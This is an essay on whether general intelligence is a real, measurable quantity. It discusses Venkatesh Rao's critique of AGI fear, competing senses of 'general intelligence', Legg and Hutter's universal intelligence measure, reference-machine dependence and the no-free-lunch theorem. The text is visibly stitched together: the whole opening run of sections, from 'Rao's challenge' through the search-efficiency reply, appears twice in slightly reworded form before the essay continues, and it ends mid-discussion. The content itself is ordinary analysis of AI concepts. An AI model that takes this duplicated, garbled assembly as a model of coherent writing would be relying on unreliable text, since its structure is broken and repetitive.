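# Is general intelligence a real quantity, and is there a threshold of generality?

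## Rao's challenge and the meanings of "general intelligence"

General intelligence is the supposed ability to cope with many different kinds of problem, as distinct from skill at one of them. Psychologists have used the term since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed it to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Many people who fear AI fear AGI in particular. Their fear depends on two assumptions: that a machine can have more or less general intelligence, and that a machine with enough of it is dangerous in a way that a calculator is not.

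In his 2022 essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer and consultant Venkatesh Rao rejected both the idea that general intelligence is a real quantity and the idea that there is a threshold of generality. He starts with a trivial computer chip, which does arithmetic better than any human, and has no objection to calling that "simple intelligence". But Rao argues that anyone who moves from the chip to a fear of general intelligence must also show two things: that general intelligence is "a coherent analogue" of what the chip has, and that a machine made increasingly general passes a "magic threshold" beyond which it is general and able to kill people in some special way.

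Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do or learn. It is separate from how hard those tasks are, which is usually called capability. For example, a calculator that handles longer numbers than its predecessor is more capable but no more general.

### Competence at one task

Nobody disputes that the chip is good at arithmetic, because arithmetic is a fixed task with a settled standard of success. Skill at such a task is narrow competence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) observed that AI's successes have been in narrow settings, perhaps because only there could researchers define their goal precisely and measure progress toward it. He lists several ways of measuring. Judges can rate a system's answers. Engineers can inspect the program and, for a task they can describe completely, prove that it always answers correctly. Two systems can play each other.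 A tester can also set a fixed list of questions with known answers, called a benchmark.

Chess shows how much a fixed task allows. Under the Elo system, the usual method of rating players, each player has a number R, and the expected score of player A against player B (one point for a win, half for a draw) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should average about 0.91 points per game. The ratings can be used to predict the results of games the two have not yet played. The rules of chess determine who won, so the result doesn't depend on the rater's tastes. The formula works for any two players with enough opponents in common, whether people or programs.

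*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses this last feature to ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the strongest human player in history, is good at chess. Measured against the best programs, he is not. That question has a clear answer, but there is no equally clear way to ask whether he is good at thinking.

Chollet states that a score on a task is the right measure of a system if and only if handling that task as specified is all that anyone wants from it. The score is a poor guide to how the system will handle situations its designer did not foresee. With enough training data or hand-coded knowledge, a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at almost any chosen task, but the same system may be helpless at the next one. General intelligence, if the term refers to anything, is supposed to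 be the ability that such a system lacks.

### Four things the term can mean

People who argue about general intelligence often have different things in mind. Four senses account for most of the confusion.

One meaning of "general intelligence" is performance over many tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two theorists of machine intelligence, condensed some 70 published definitions into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This leaves open which tasks count and whether a system must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by these two questions. The tasks can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important things humans can do, which gives eight possible definitions.

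Psychologists instead mean a general factor, *g*, which is a statistical variable computed from a population's test scores. It describes how abilities vary together from person to person. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that *g* concerns the correlations between abilities, not how many abilities anyone has. A population of identical geniuses would have no *g* because their scores would not vary.

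In a third sense, general intelligence is whatever lets humans learn more domains than chimpanzees can. It is a trait of the species that practically every human has, so differences between people reveal little about it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appeals to something like this when he marvels that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess and the Boeing 747.

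The last sense is human-level AI. One definition requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while another requires it to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find that such definitions rest on incompatible values and assumptions, and public verdicts differ accordingly. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Within weeks, a commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI had arrived. Salvaggio (2026), who disagrees with the commentary, writes in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it reached this verdict by holding machines to the standard we apply to people, instead of requiring perfection. Human-level AI is a point on a scale, and the scale itself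 has to come from some other sense of general intelligence.

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, said publicly that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because the term is meant to designate human-level intelligence and human intelligence is specialised. Hassabis called this "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain is general because its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Both could be right, since LeCun was talking about how well humans perform over all possible tasks and Hassabis about what they could learn in principle.

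Such shifts in meaning do more harm within a single argument. Suppose someone argues that strong chess players are highly intelligent, that a certain program beats them all, and that the program must therefore be even more intelligent and will do well at other things. The first step is reasonable for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, as Chollet points out, so a person who plays well has used an ability to learn that could have served for many other skills. "Intelligent" refers there to the learning ability that humans share, but in the conclusion it refers to performance over many tasks. The inference from one to the other fails for the program because it acquired its skill differently. Its engineers may have written the skill in, or let it play millions of games against itself, and neither gives any reason to think that it could learn to cook. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never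 demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range.

### Rao's argument, step by step

Rao accepts that AI is dangerous, but he puts its risks in the same class as collapsing bridges and nuclear weapons that can end the world. Killer drones, misread X-rays and a faulty software update that causes a pile-up of self-driving cars are hard problems for ordinary engineering. He disputes the fear that AI is dangerous in a way that no other technology is. He traces that fear to a habit of crediting machines with "super" versions of traits that we perceive in ourselves and understand badly. He calls these pseudo-traits and lists sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence.

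Rao uses "pseudo-trait" for a term that refers to something real but is so ill-posed that no inference using it is reliable. He takes the underlying idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a grammatical sentence can seem to make sense and still be nonsense. One of Rao's examples is "Water is triangular." He compares the vocabulary of AI fear to an old sea chart marked with dragons. The sea is real and has real dangers, such as storms and sharks, but a captain who relies on the chart will pack spells. A spear bought for dragons might work on sharks, but only by luck.

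Rao also argues that the ability to think more moves ahead does not show that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. People notice that they can think two moves ahead in a game while a program can think thirty ahead, and they take the fact that this number can keep rising as evidence for the idea. They often cite AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. Rao's counterexample is a bus timetable, which "arguably thinks 1000 moves ahead" before it starts to repeat. By the same reasoning, the timetable is smarter than any passenger who cannot memorise it.

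The obvious objection is that a timetable cannot cope with a diversion. If roadworks close a street, the schedule is wrong until somebody prints a new one, while the driver simply turns down the next street. Chollet's paper gives a deeper reason why the timetable is not an example of intelligence. He warns against confusing the process of intelligence with the object it produces, and a timetable is an object produced by the planner's thinking. This does not rescue "moves ahead" as a measure, however. If intelligence lies in the response to changed circumstances, nobody has shown that depth of look-ahead in Go tracks it. Go players never face anything like a closed street, because Go is, as Rao himself remarks, a closed world in which the player's map and the territory are the same thing.

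Rao's last step is the most contentious. He holds that only an entity that has experience can have a trait such as intelligence. Philosophers often describe having experience as there being "something it is like" to be that entity, a phrase associated with Thomas Nagel's article on what it is like for a bat to be a bat. On Rao's view, if there is nothing it is like to be a machine, calling it superintelligent makes no more sense than Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of blue.

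Rao does not rule out experience in computers. He imagines a salamander whose neurons are replaced one at a time by silicon circuits with the same function, and sees no good reason why its experience must disappear along the way, or why it could not. But he denies that the AI of 2022 had any experience. OpenAI's text model GPT-3 and image generator DALL-E 2 learned from material scraped off the internet, which in his view is not about anything in the way that an infant's field of vision is about the world. An infant learns to separate itself from its surroundings because there really are surroundings. A robot with a body and a place in space might do the same, and might then pose a real alignment problem, the problem of making its aims agree with ours. He thinks reaching that point is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

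### Does the argument need experience?

One reply to this last step is that intelligence can mean efficiency at search. Suppose that one design in a million would do some job. Blind sampling needs a million tries on average. A searcher that needs only a thousand has cut the work by a factor of a thousand, or about ten bits (each bit halves the search), and that figure is well defined whether or not the searcher is conscious. The standard example is evolution, which is not conscious and has no plans, but occasionally produces a virus that brings a civilisation to a halt. With unlimited computing power, a blind search through designs for industrial robots could be just as dangerous. Real computers are limited, so a search must be efficient to achieve much in practice.

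I find no good answer to this in Rao's essay, so far as experience is concerned.

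## Rao's challenge and the meanings of "general intelligence"

General intelligence is the supposed ability to cope with many different kinds of problem, as distinct from skill at one of them. Psychologists have used the term since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed general intelligence to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine with abilities at least as broad as a person's, and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind aim to build one. Many people who fear artificial intelligence (AI) fear this kind of machine in particular. Their fear depends on the assumptions that a machine can have more or less general intelligence and that a machine with enough of it is dangerous in a way that a calculator is not.

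In his 2022 essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer and consultant Venkatesh Rao rejects both the idea that general intelligence is a real quantity and the idea that there is a threshold of generality. He starts with a trivial computer chip, which does arithmetic better than any human, and has no objection to calling that "simple intelligence". But he argues that anyone who wants to get from the chip to a fear of general intelligence must show two more things. The first is that general intelligence is "a coherent analogue" of what the chip has. The second is that, as a machine becomes more general, it passes a "magic threshold" beyond which it is general and able to kill people in some special way.

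Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn. It is distinct from capability, the usual word for how hard those tasks are. A calculator that handles longer numbers than its predecessor is more capable but no more general.

### Competence at one task

Nobody disputes that the chip is good at arithmetic, because arithmetic is a fixed task with a settled standard of success. This kind of skill is narrow competence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) suggests that AI has succeeded in narrow settings because only there could researchers say precisely what they wanted and measure whether they were getting it. He lists several ways to measure this. Judges can rate a system's answers. Engineers can inspect the program and, if they can describe the task completely, prove that it always answers correctly. Two systems can play each other. Or a tester can set a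 fixed list of questions with known answers, called a benchmark.

Chess shows how much a fixed task allows. Under the Elo system, the usual method of rating players, each player has a number R, and the expected score of player A against player B (one point for a win, half for a draw) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should therefore average about 0.91 points a game. This is a prediction about games the two have not yet played. The rules of chess determine who won, so the ratings do not depend on the rater's tastes. The formula works for any two players with enough opponents in common, whether they are people or programs.

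Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use such a comparison in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* to ask whether Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player in history, is good at chess. Compared with the best programs, he is not. That question has a clear answer, but there is no equally clear way to ask whether Carlsen is good at thinking.

Chollet states that a score on a task is the right measure if and only if handling that task as specified is all that anyone wants of the system. The score is a poor guide to how the system will handle situations its designer did not foresee. With enough training data or hand-coded knowledge, a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a chosen task, and the system may still be unable to do the next one. If "general intelligence" refers to anything, it is supposed to be what such a system lacks.

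### Four things the term can mean

People who argue about general intelligence often have different things in mind, and four senses account for most of the confusion.

One meaning of "general intelligence" is performance over many tasks. Chollet quotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two theorists of machine intelligence, who condensed some 70 published definitions into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This leaves open which tasks count and whether a system must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by these two questions. The tasks that count can be anything at all, anything important, anything that humans can do, or the important things that humans can do. Combining the answers to both questions gives eight possible definitions.

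Psychologists, by contrast, use "general intelligence" to mean the general factor, *g*, a statistical variable they compute from a population's test scores. It describes how abilities vary together from person to person, so a population of identical geniuses would have no *g*. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that *g* concerns the correlations between abilities and not simply how many there are.

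In a third sense, general intelligence is whatever lets humans learn more domains than chimpanzees can. Practically every human has it, so it is a trait of the species, and comparing people with each other reveals little about it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appealed to something like this in a public argument in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he marvelled that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess and the Boeing 747.

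The last sense is human-level AI. Among the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues tabulate, one requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and another requires it to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions. Public verdicts differ accordingly. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Within weeks, a commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI had arrived. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, explains that the commentary held machines to the standard we apply to people instead of requiring perfection. Human-level AI is a point on a scale, and that scale has to come from some other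 sense of general intelligence.

Hassabis was arguing with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues. LeCun had said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because people use the term for human-level intelligence and human intelligence is specialised. The Decoder reported that Hassabis accused him of confusing general with universal intelligence, and argued that a brain is general because its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Both could be right, because LeCun was talking about how well humans actually perform over the whole range of tasks, and Hassabis about what they could learn in principle.

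Such shifts in meaning do more harm within a single argument. Suppose somebody reasons that strong chess players are highly intelligent, that a certain program beats them all, and that the program must therefore be more intelligent and will do well at other things. The first step is reasonable for people. As Chollet points out, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well has used an ability to learn that could have been applied to many other skills. "Intelligent" refers there to the learning ability that humans share, but in the conclusion it refers to performance over many tasks. Nothing connects the two in the program's case, because it acquired its skill differently. Its engineers may have written the skill in or let it play millions of games against itself, and neither is a reason to think that it could learn an unrelated skill such as cooking. Chollet concludes that skill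 at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself consists of acquiring skills across a broad range.

### Rao's argument, step by step

Rao accepts that AI carries risks, such as killer drones, misread X-rays and a faulty software update that causes a pile-up of Teslas. He puts them in the same class as bridge collapses and nuclear weapons that can end the world, and treats them as hard problems for ordinary engineering. He argues against the fear that AI is dangerous in a way that no other technology is. He traces that fear to a habit of crediting machines with "super" versions of traits that we perceive in ourselves and understand badly. He lists sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence, and calls them pseudo-traits.

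Rao says a pseudo-trait refers to something real, but in terms so ill-posed that they support no inferences. He borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's notion of philosophical nonsense, in which a sentence is grammatical and seems to make sense but means nothing. One of Rao's examples is "Water is triangular." He compares the vocabulary of AI fear to an old sea chart marked with dragons. The sea has real dangers, storms and sharks, but a captain who relies on the chart will pack spells against the dragons. A spear bought for dragons may also work on sharks, but only by luck.

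People then extrapolate from their own ability to think two moves ahead in a game to a mind that thinks thirty moves ahead. They treat the larger number as evidence that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea, and cite AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, as an example. Rao replies that a printed bus timetable "arguably thinks 1000 moves ahead" before it starts to repeat, so by this reasoning it is smarter than any passenger who cannot memorise it.

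A timetable is not an example of intelligence, because it cannot adapt to change. If roadworks close a street, the schedule stays wrong until somebody prints a new one, while the driver can turn down the next street. Chollet gives a deeper reason when he warns against confusing the process of intelligence with the object it produces. A timetable is such an object, produced by the planner's thinking. Rejecting the timetable as an example does not rescue "moves ahead" as a measure, however. If intelligence lies in responding to changed circumstances, depth of look-ahead in Go is no evidence of it, because nothing outside the rules can happen on the board. Rao himself remarks that Go is a closed world, in which the player's map and the territory are the same thing.

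Rao's last step is the most contentious. He holds that a trait such as intelligence needs an entity that "there is something it is like to be". Philosophers use this phrase, which comes from Thomas Nagel's article about what it is like to be a bat, to mean that the entity has experience. In Rao's view, calling a machine without experience superintelligent makes no more sense than Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of blue.

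Rao does not rule out experience in computers. He imagines a salamander whose neurons are replaced one at a time by silicon circuits with the same function, and finds no good reason why its experience must disappear along the way, or why it could not. But he denies that the AI of 2022 had any experience. GPT-3, a text model from OpenAI, and DALL-E 2, its image generator, had learned from material scraped off the internet, which in his view is not about anything in the way that an infant's field of vision is about the world. An infant learns to separate itself from its surroundings because there really are surroundings. A robot with a body and a place in space might do the same, and might then pose a real alignment problem, the problem of making its aims agree with ours. He considers reaching that point about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

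### Does the challenge depend on experience?

One reply to this last step is that intelligence can simply mean efficiency at search. Suppose that one design in a million would do some job. Blind sampling needs a million tries on average. A searcher that needs only a thousand has cut the work by a factor of a thousand, or about ten bits (each bit halves the search). That figure is well defined whether or not the searcher is conscious. Evolution, for example, is not conscious and has no plans, yet it occasionally produces a virus that brings a civilisation to a halt.

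This succeeds as an answer about experience but only partly meets the first demand. The ten bits measure one search through one set of designs, and the same searcher may do very badly on other problems. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result showing that no single algorithm works best for every problem. To combine many search efficiencies into one quantity, somebody has to decide which problems to include and how much weight to give each.

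Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, granted that a powerful AI may need a body, but argued that people will eventually build AIs with bodies, so the case for concern is unchanged. In a comment that a reader copied to the page of Rao's essay, he asked which of three things Rao believed: that nobody will ever make AI this way, that such an AI would not want to crush humanity, or that it could not. Rao answered that any AI with a full experience of the world would also have properties that bring it within ordinary risk management, so that living with it would resemble living with sharks or the Covid virus. He added that an agent's power over the world levels off as its computing power grows, and that humans are already near the plateau. This second claim does not depend on anything about experience. Rao's main support for it was a guess about why evolution has produced nothing cleverer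 than us, so his proposed ceiling needs evidence as much as his opponents' proposed threshold does.

Rao's description of models that learn from the internet has held up least well. In 2022 he held that such a model could at best have a dreamlike experience with some sense of time but none of space, distance or physics. Within months Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had startled its first users, and Rao (2023), in *Text is All You Need*, conceded that statistically digested text is enough for what he called personhood, the capacity to make people treat a thing unironically as a person. He still thought a body was necessary for the fullest kind of AI. In *Commodity Intelligence* (2026), he lists fields in which seemingly poor data turn out to contain a great deal of regular structure, including the recovery of three-dimensional geometry from photographs. This is hard to reconcile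 with the premise that scraped data carry no trace of space, though he does not present it as a retraction and it does not establish what a model experiences. In 2022 the closest comparison he could find for a dangerous model of this kind was a deranged stranger with a brick, but *Commodity Intelligence* accepts that OpenAI's proof of a mathematical problem that had stood for 80 years may have been beyond human mathematicians.

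Rao's objection to the word "general" has lasted longer than the premise behind it. He now says that people confuse two meanings of the word, "generally available" (as in the general knowledge that quizzes test) and "universal". He argues that today's models are general in the first sense, and that they perform worse outside the material they were trained on. Testing that claim doesn't require a theory of consciousness.

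The two demands survive in the same way. The first asks for an analogue of what a chip has, and a chip that does arithmetic presumably has no experience. If narrow competence doesn't require experience, it is hard to see why wider competence would. The second survives because a virus can kill on a large scale without there being anything it is like to be a virus. Rao's scepticism about AGI also predates his use of Nagel. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, a thread of short posts, Rao (2021) called AGI an ill-posed concept, denied that humans are general intelligences either, and likened the hope of reaching AGI through better AI to the hope that better aeroplanes will converge on a time machine. Goldfeder and colleagues leave experience to philosophers and still reject the leading definitions of AGI, because they consider each one infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess.

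### What would meet the two demands

The chess rating suggests what a coherent measure of general intelligence would require. First, the measure should not depend on arbitrary choices. Suppose one system scores 90 on language tasks and 30 on spatial tasks, while another scores 50 and 70. With equal weights, they tie at 60. If language counts double, the first system leads by 70 to 57; if spatial tasks count double, it trails by 50 to 63. Unless there is a nonarbitrary way to choose the task weighting, which is how much each task counts, the ranking depends on the weights as much as on the systems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* holds that no such way exists. In its view, general intelligence is a real ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but it "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity". One could still call a system more intelligent than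 another if it did better at everything, but if neither did, there would often be no answer as to which was more intelligent.

The measure should also predict performance on new tasks. An average of past results only summarizes them, and a developer who knows which tasks are included can raise the average by training on those tasks. A chess rating is useful because it predicts the results of future games. Similarly, a measure of general intelligence would use a system's results on some tasks to predict its success at different kinds of tasks that it has not encountered.

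It should also apply across kinds of mind, so that the same score means the same thing for a person, a chimpanzee and a program. The argument from chess skill failed on this requirement, and IQ scores carry the same risk. We may learn a good deal about a person's other abilities from an IQ score, but *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that we cannot use one to make assumptions about a machine's. Goldfeder and colleagues add that humans will count as general by construction on a measure built around what humans do well.

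To meet the second demand, defenders of a threshold first have to say roughly where it lies. A threshold is a point on a scale where a small increase produces a large or qualitative change, so they also have to name the scale, which might be the length of task that an AI agent can complete. If they can locate the threshold only after the change has happened, no observation could count against their claim.

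They also have to explain what mechanism causes the change at that point. Without that explanation, a sudden jump in results is weak evidence, because the scoring may have produced it. For example, a student who improves steadily all year can go from failing to passing in a single day.

Finally, the change has to bring dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could enable severe harm, such as advanced cyber attacks or help with biological weapons. A machine might cross a real threshold and become able to learn any board game without making anyone worse off. A program that could only design pathogens would be extremely dangerous but not general. Evidence that an AI system is dangerous therefore does not meet the second demand unless the danger came with the generality.

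## Scoring an agent over every possible task

The most literal way to meet the first demand is to take the kind of score that a chip earns at arithmetic, work one out for every task there is, and add them up. Legg and Hutter proposed this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they turned their one-sentence summary of the definitions into a formula for an agent's score, Υ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

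The agent, π, can be anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, such as a program or a person pushing buttons. An environment, μ, is a task together with its surroundings. It takes turns with the agent, sending an observation and a reward and receiving an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and a correct guess earns a dollar. The agent should always guess one if the coins are fair, but an agent that keeps count will notice if they are biased and change its guess.

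V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter scale rewards so they never add up to more than 1, which keeps V between 0 and 1. E contains every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The program must run on a particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth.

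Some environments have to count for more than others, because E is infinite and any equal weight above zero would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. Answering 58 is not a logical mistake, but an intelligence test would mark it wrong. Because simple environments have more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations will score higher on average.

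The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's world-champion-level chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. But the formula gives extreme weight to simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Skill at engineering or medicine would presumably hardly affect the score. Legg and Hutter themselves were unsure whether a human would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling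 input from the human senses.

### The choice of reference machine

Program length depends on the computer. On one machine, the shortest programs for three environments might take 1, 2 and 3 bits. A second machine with built-in instructions that suit the third environment might change those lengths to 3, 2 and 1.

| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
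|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The two agents are the same in both cases, but A scores higher on the first machine (0.525 to 0.45) and B scores higher on the second (0.6375 to 0.2625).

The standard reassurance about Kolmogorov complexity is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine (one that can run every program, given enough time and memory) can imitate any other if it first loads a translating program, or compiler. Switching machines therefore changes the complexity of anything by at most the compiler's length, c bits, and changes each weight by at most a factor of 2^c. But the ranking of agents can still change within these limits. In the example, it reverses even though no complexity changes by more than two bits. For the theorem to guarantee that an agent keeps its lead, the agent's weighted gains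 over its rival must be more than 2^(2c) times its weighted losses, which is 16 times when c is 2. A's gains are 0.3, only about 1.3 times its losses of 0.225.

Real compilers are much longer than two bits. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) puts the constants in one of its own theorems, which are also the lengths of short programs, at around 100 to 500. A 100-bit compiler would be as long as the descriptions of the most complex environments that noticeably affect the score, so the theorem would allow the weights that matter to be almost completely reshuffled.

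*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of machine. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI always takes the action with the greatest expected reward under a given machine's weights, so by construction it has the highest possible score on that machine. But a second machine can be designed to give 99.9% of the weight to one environment, which gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action and full reward forever after any other. On the second machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The remaining 0.1% of the weight covers all the other environments, so the new score is still a sum over every computable task.

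One can also choose a reference machine that brings any given computable agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the agent does nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, for any single environment, one can choose a machine so that an agent's performance there determines its score almost exactly.

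The invariance theorem is more useful for prediction than for agents. A predictor that favours simple hypotheses makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, add that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that a predictor with plenty of background knowledge effectively never has a short sequence to work from. An agent is worse off because it sees only the results of its own actions, whereas a predictor finds out the right answer whatever it guessed. Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which AIXI expects any departure from some fixed routine to bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields a reasonable reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers that this expectation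 was wrong.

To rule out contrived machines, Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Legg and Joel Veness later tested a version of the measure on real programs in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated environments by sampling random programs for one simple machine, and minor modifications to that machine didn't change their results qualitatively. This is mildly encouraging, but they tried only that machine and minor variants of it, so the results are weak evidence about other designs.

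Nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural machines, either. One could require a short compiler in each direction between a candidate and some standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard. The test is also less strict than it looks, because by Leike and Hutter's figures, the machine that traps AIXI in a routine worth as little as 0.001 needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one.

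Without weighting the environments, no agent can be ranked above another across all computable environments, if ranking higher means doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove this by finding the first point at which two agents choose differently and constructing an environment that, from then on, rewards the supposedly inferior agent and gives the other nothing.

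### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorem

A finite list of tasks can at least be weighted equally, and the no-free-lunch theorem covers that case. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, a learner sees the correct labels for some items and has to guess the rest. If every possible labelling is equally likely, all learners have the same expected error on the unseen items, which is one half when there are two labels.

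The smallest interesting case has two input bits and one output bit. There are four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), and each can have the output 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. Suppose a learner knows the outputs for the first three inputs and has to guess the fourth. Each row of the table gives one possible set of three known outputs and the two functions that fit it. A function outputs 1 when its description is true.

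| Outputs for 00, 01, 10 | Function that outputs 0 for 11 | Function that outputs 1 for 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never true | both bits are 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | only the first bit is 1 | the first bit is 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | only the second bit is 1 | the second bit is 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | exactly one bit is 1 | at least one bit is 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | neither bit is 1 | the bits are equal |
| 1, 0, 1 | the second bit is 0 | the first bit is at least as large as the second |
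| 1, 1, 0 | the first bit is 0 | the second bit is at least as large as the first |
| 1, 1, 1 | at least one bit is 0 | always true |

Any rule the learner follows makes one guess per row, and that guess is right for one of the two functions and wrong for the other. Every rule is therefore right for exactly 8 of the 16. A learner that sees 0, 0, 0 and guesses another 0 will be right if the function is never true and wrong if it is true when both bits are 1. A learner that guesses 1 instead is right equally often across all 16 functions.

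Experience does not help with new inputs unless the learner starts with some bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an infinite population of creatures, each born with its own fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Each day the creatures all receive the same input, and only those that give the correct output survive. If every function is equally common at the start, a creature that survives the first three days has only a 1 in 19 chance of surviving a new input on the fourth. Natural selection has removed the creatures that got the earlier inputs wrong, but the survivors' outputs for the new input are still spread evenly over all 19 possibilities.

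Weighting every possible task equally is useless as a measure of intelligence, because every learner gets the same overall score. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that every notion of general learning depends on a distribution of tasks. Any claim that one learner is better than another in general assumes that some tasks count for more than others.

### Is the real world simple?

Legg and Hutter answered the no-free-lunch objection by pointing out that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over environments, which they do not use. Lattimore and Hutter argue that nobody should use one. Under a uniform distribution, a green sky tomorrow is just as likely as a blue one, even if the sky has been blue for 1,000 years. They replace it with a distribution that favours simple problems, and prove that some algorithm then has an expected error below one half.

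They call this result "extremely weak", and it is, because it shows only that the error falls below one half, not by how much. They doubt that even the best algorithm would do well without good training data. In their example, the task is to output the first bit of a four-bit string, and the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0. All eight outputs are 0, so the simplest hypothesis is that the output is always 0, and the learner gets every remaining string wrong.

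Real data provide better evidence. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) observe that random labels are almost always incompressible, so no model of limited size can predict a large set of them appreciably better than chance. When they used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, most of the sets of labels shrank a great deal. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as images and gave them to convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, even though the tables have no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 and untrained language models both assigned higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single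 learner with a bias toward simplicity can serve many unrelated domains.

This does answer anyone who cites the theorem to show that a widely competent learner is impossible, because real problems share structure that a learner can exploit. Researchers may collect data mainly where they expect a pattern, but those are also the sort of problems people want a learner for.

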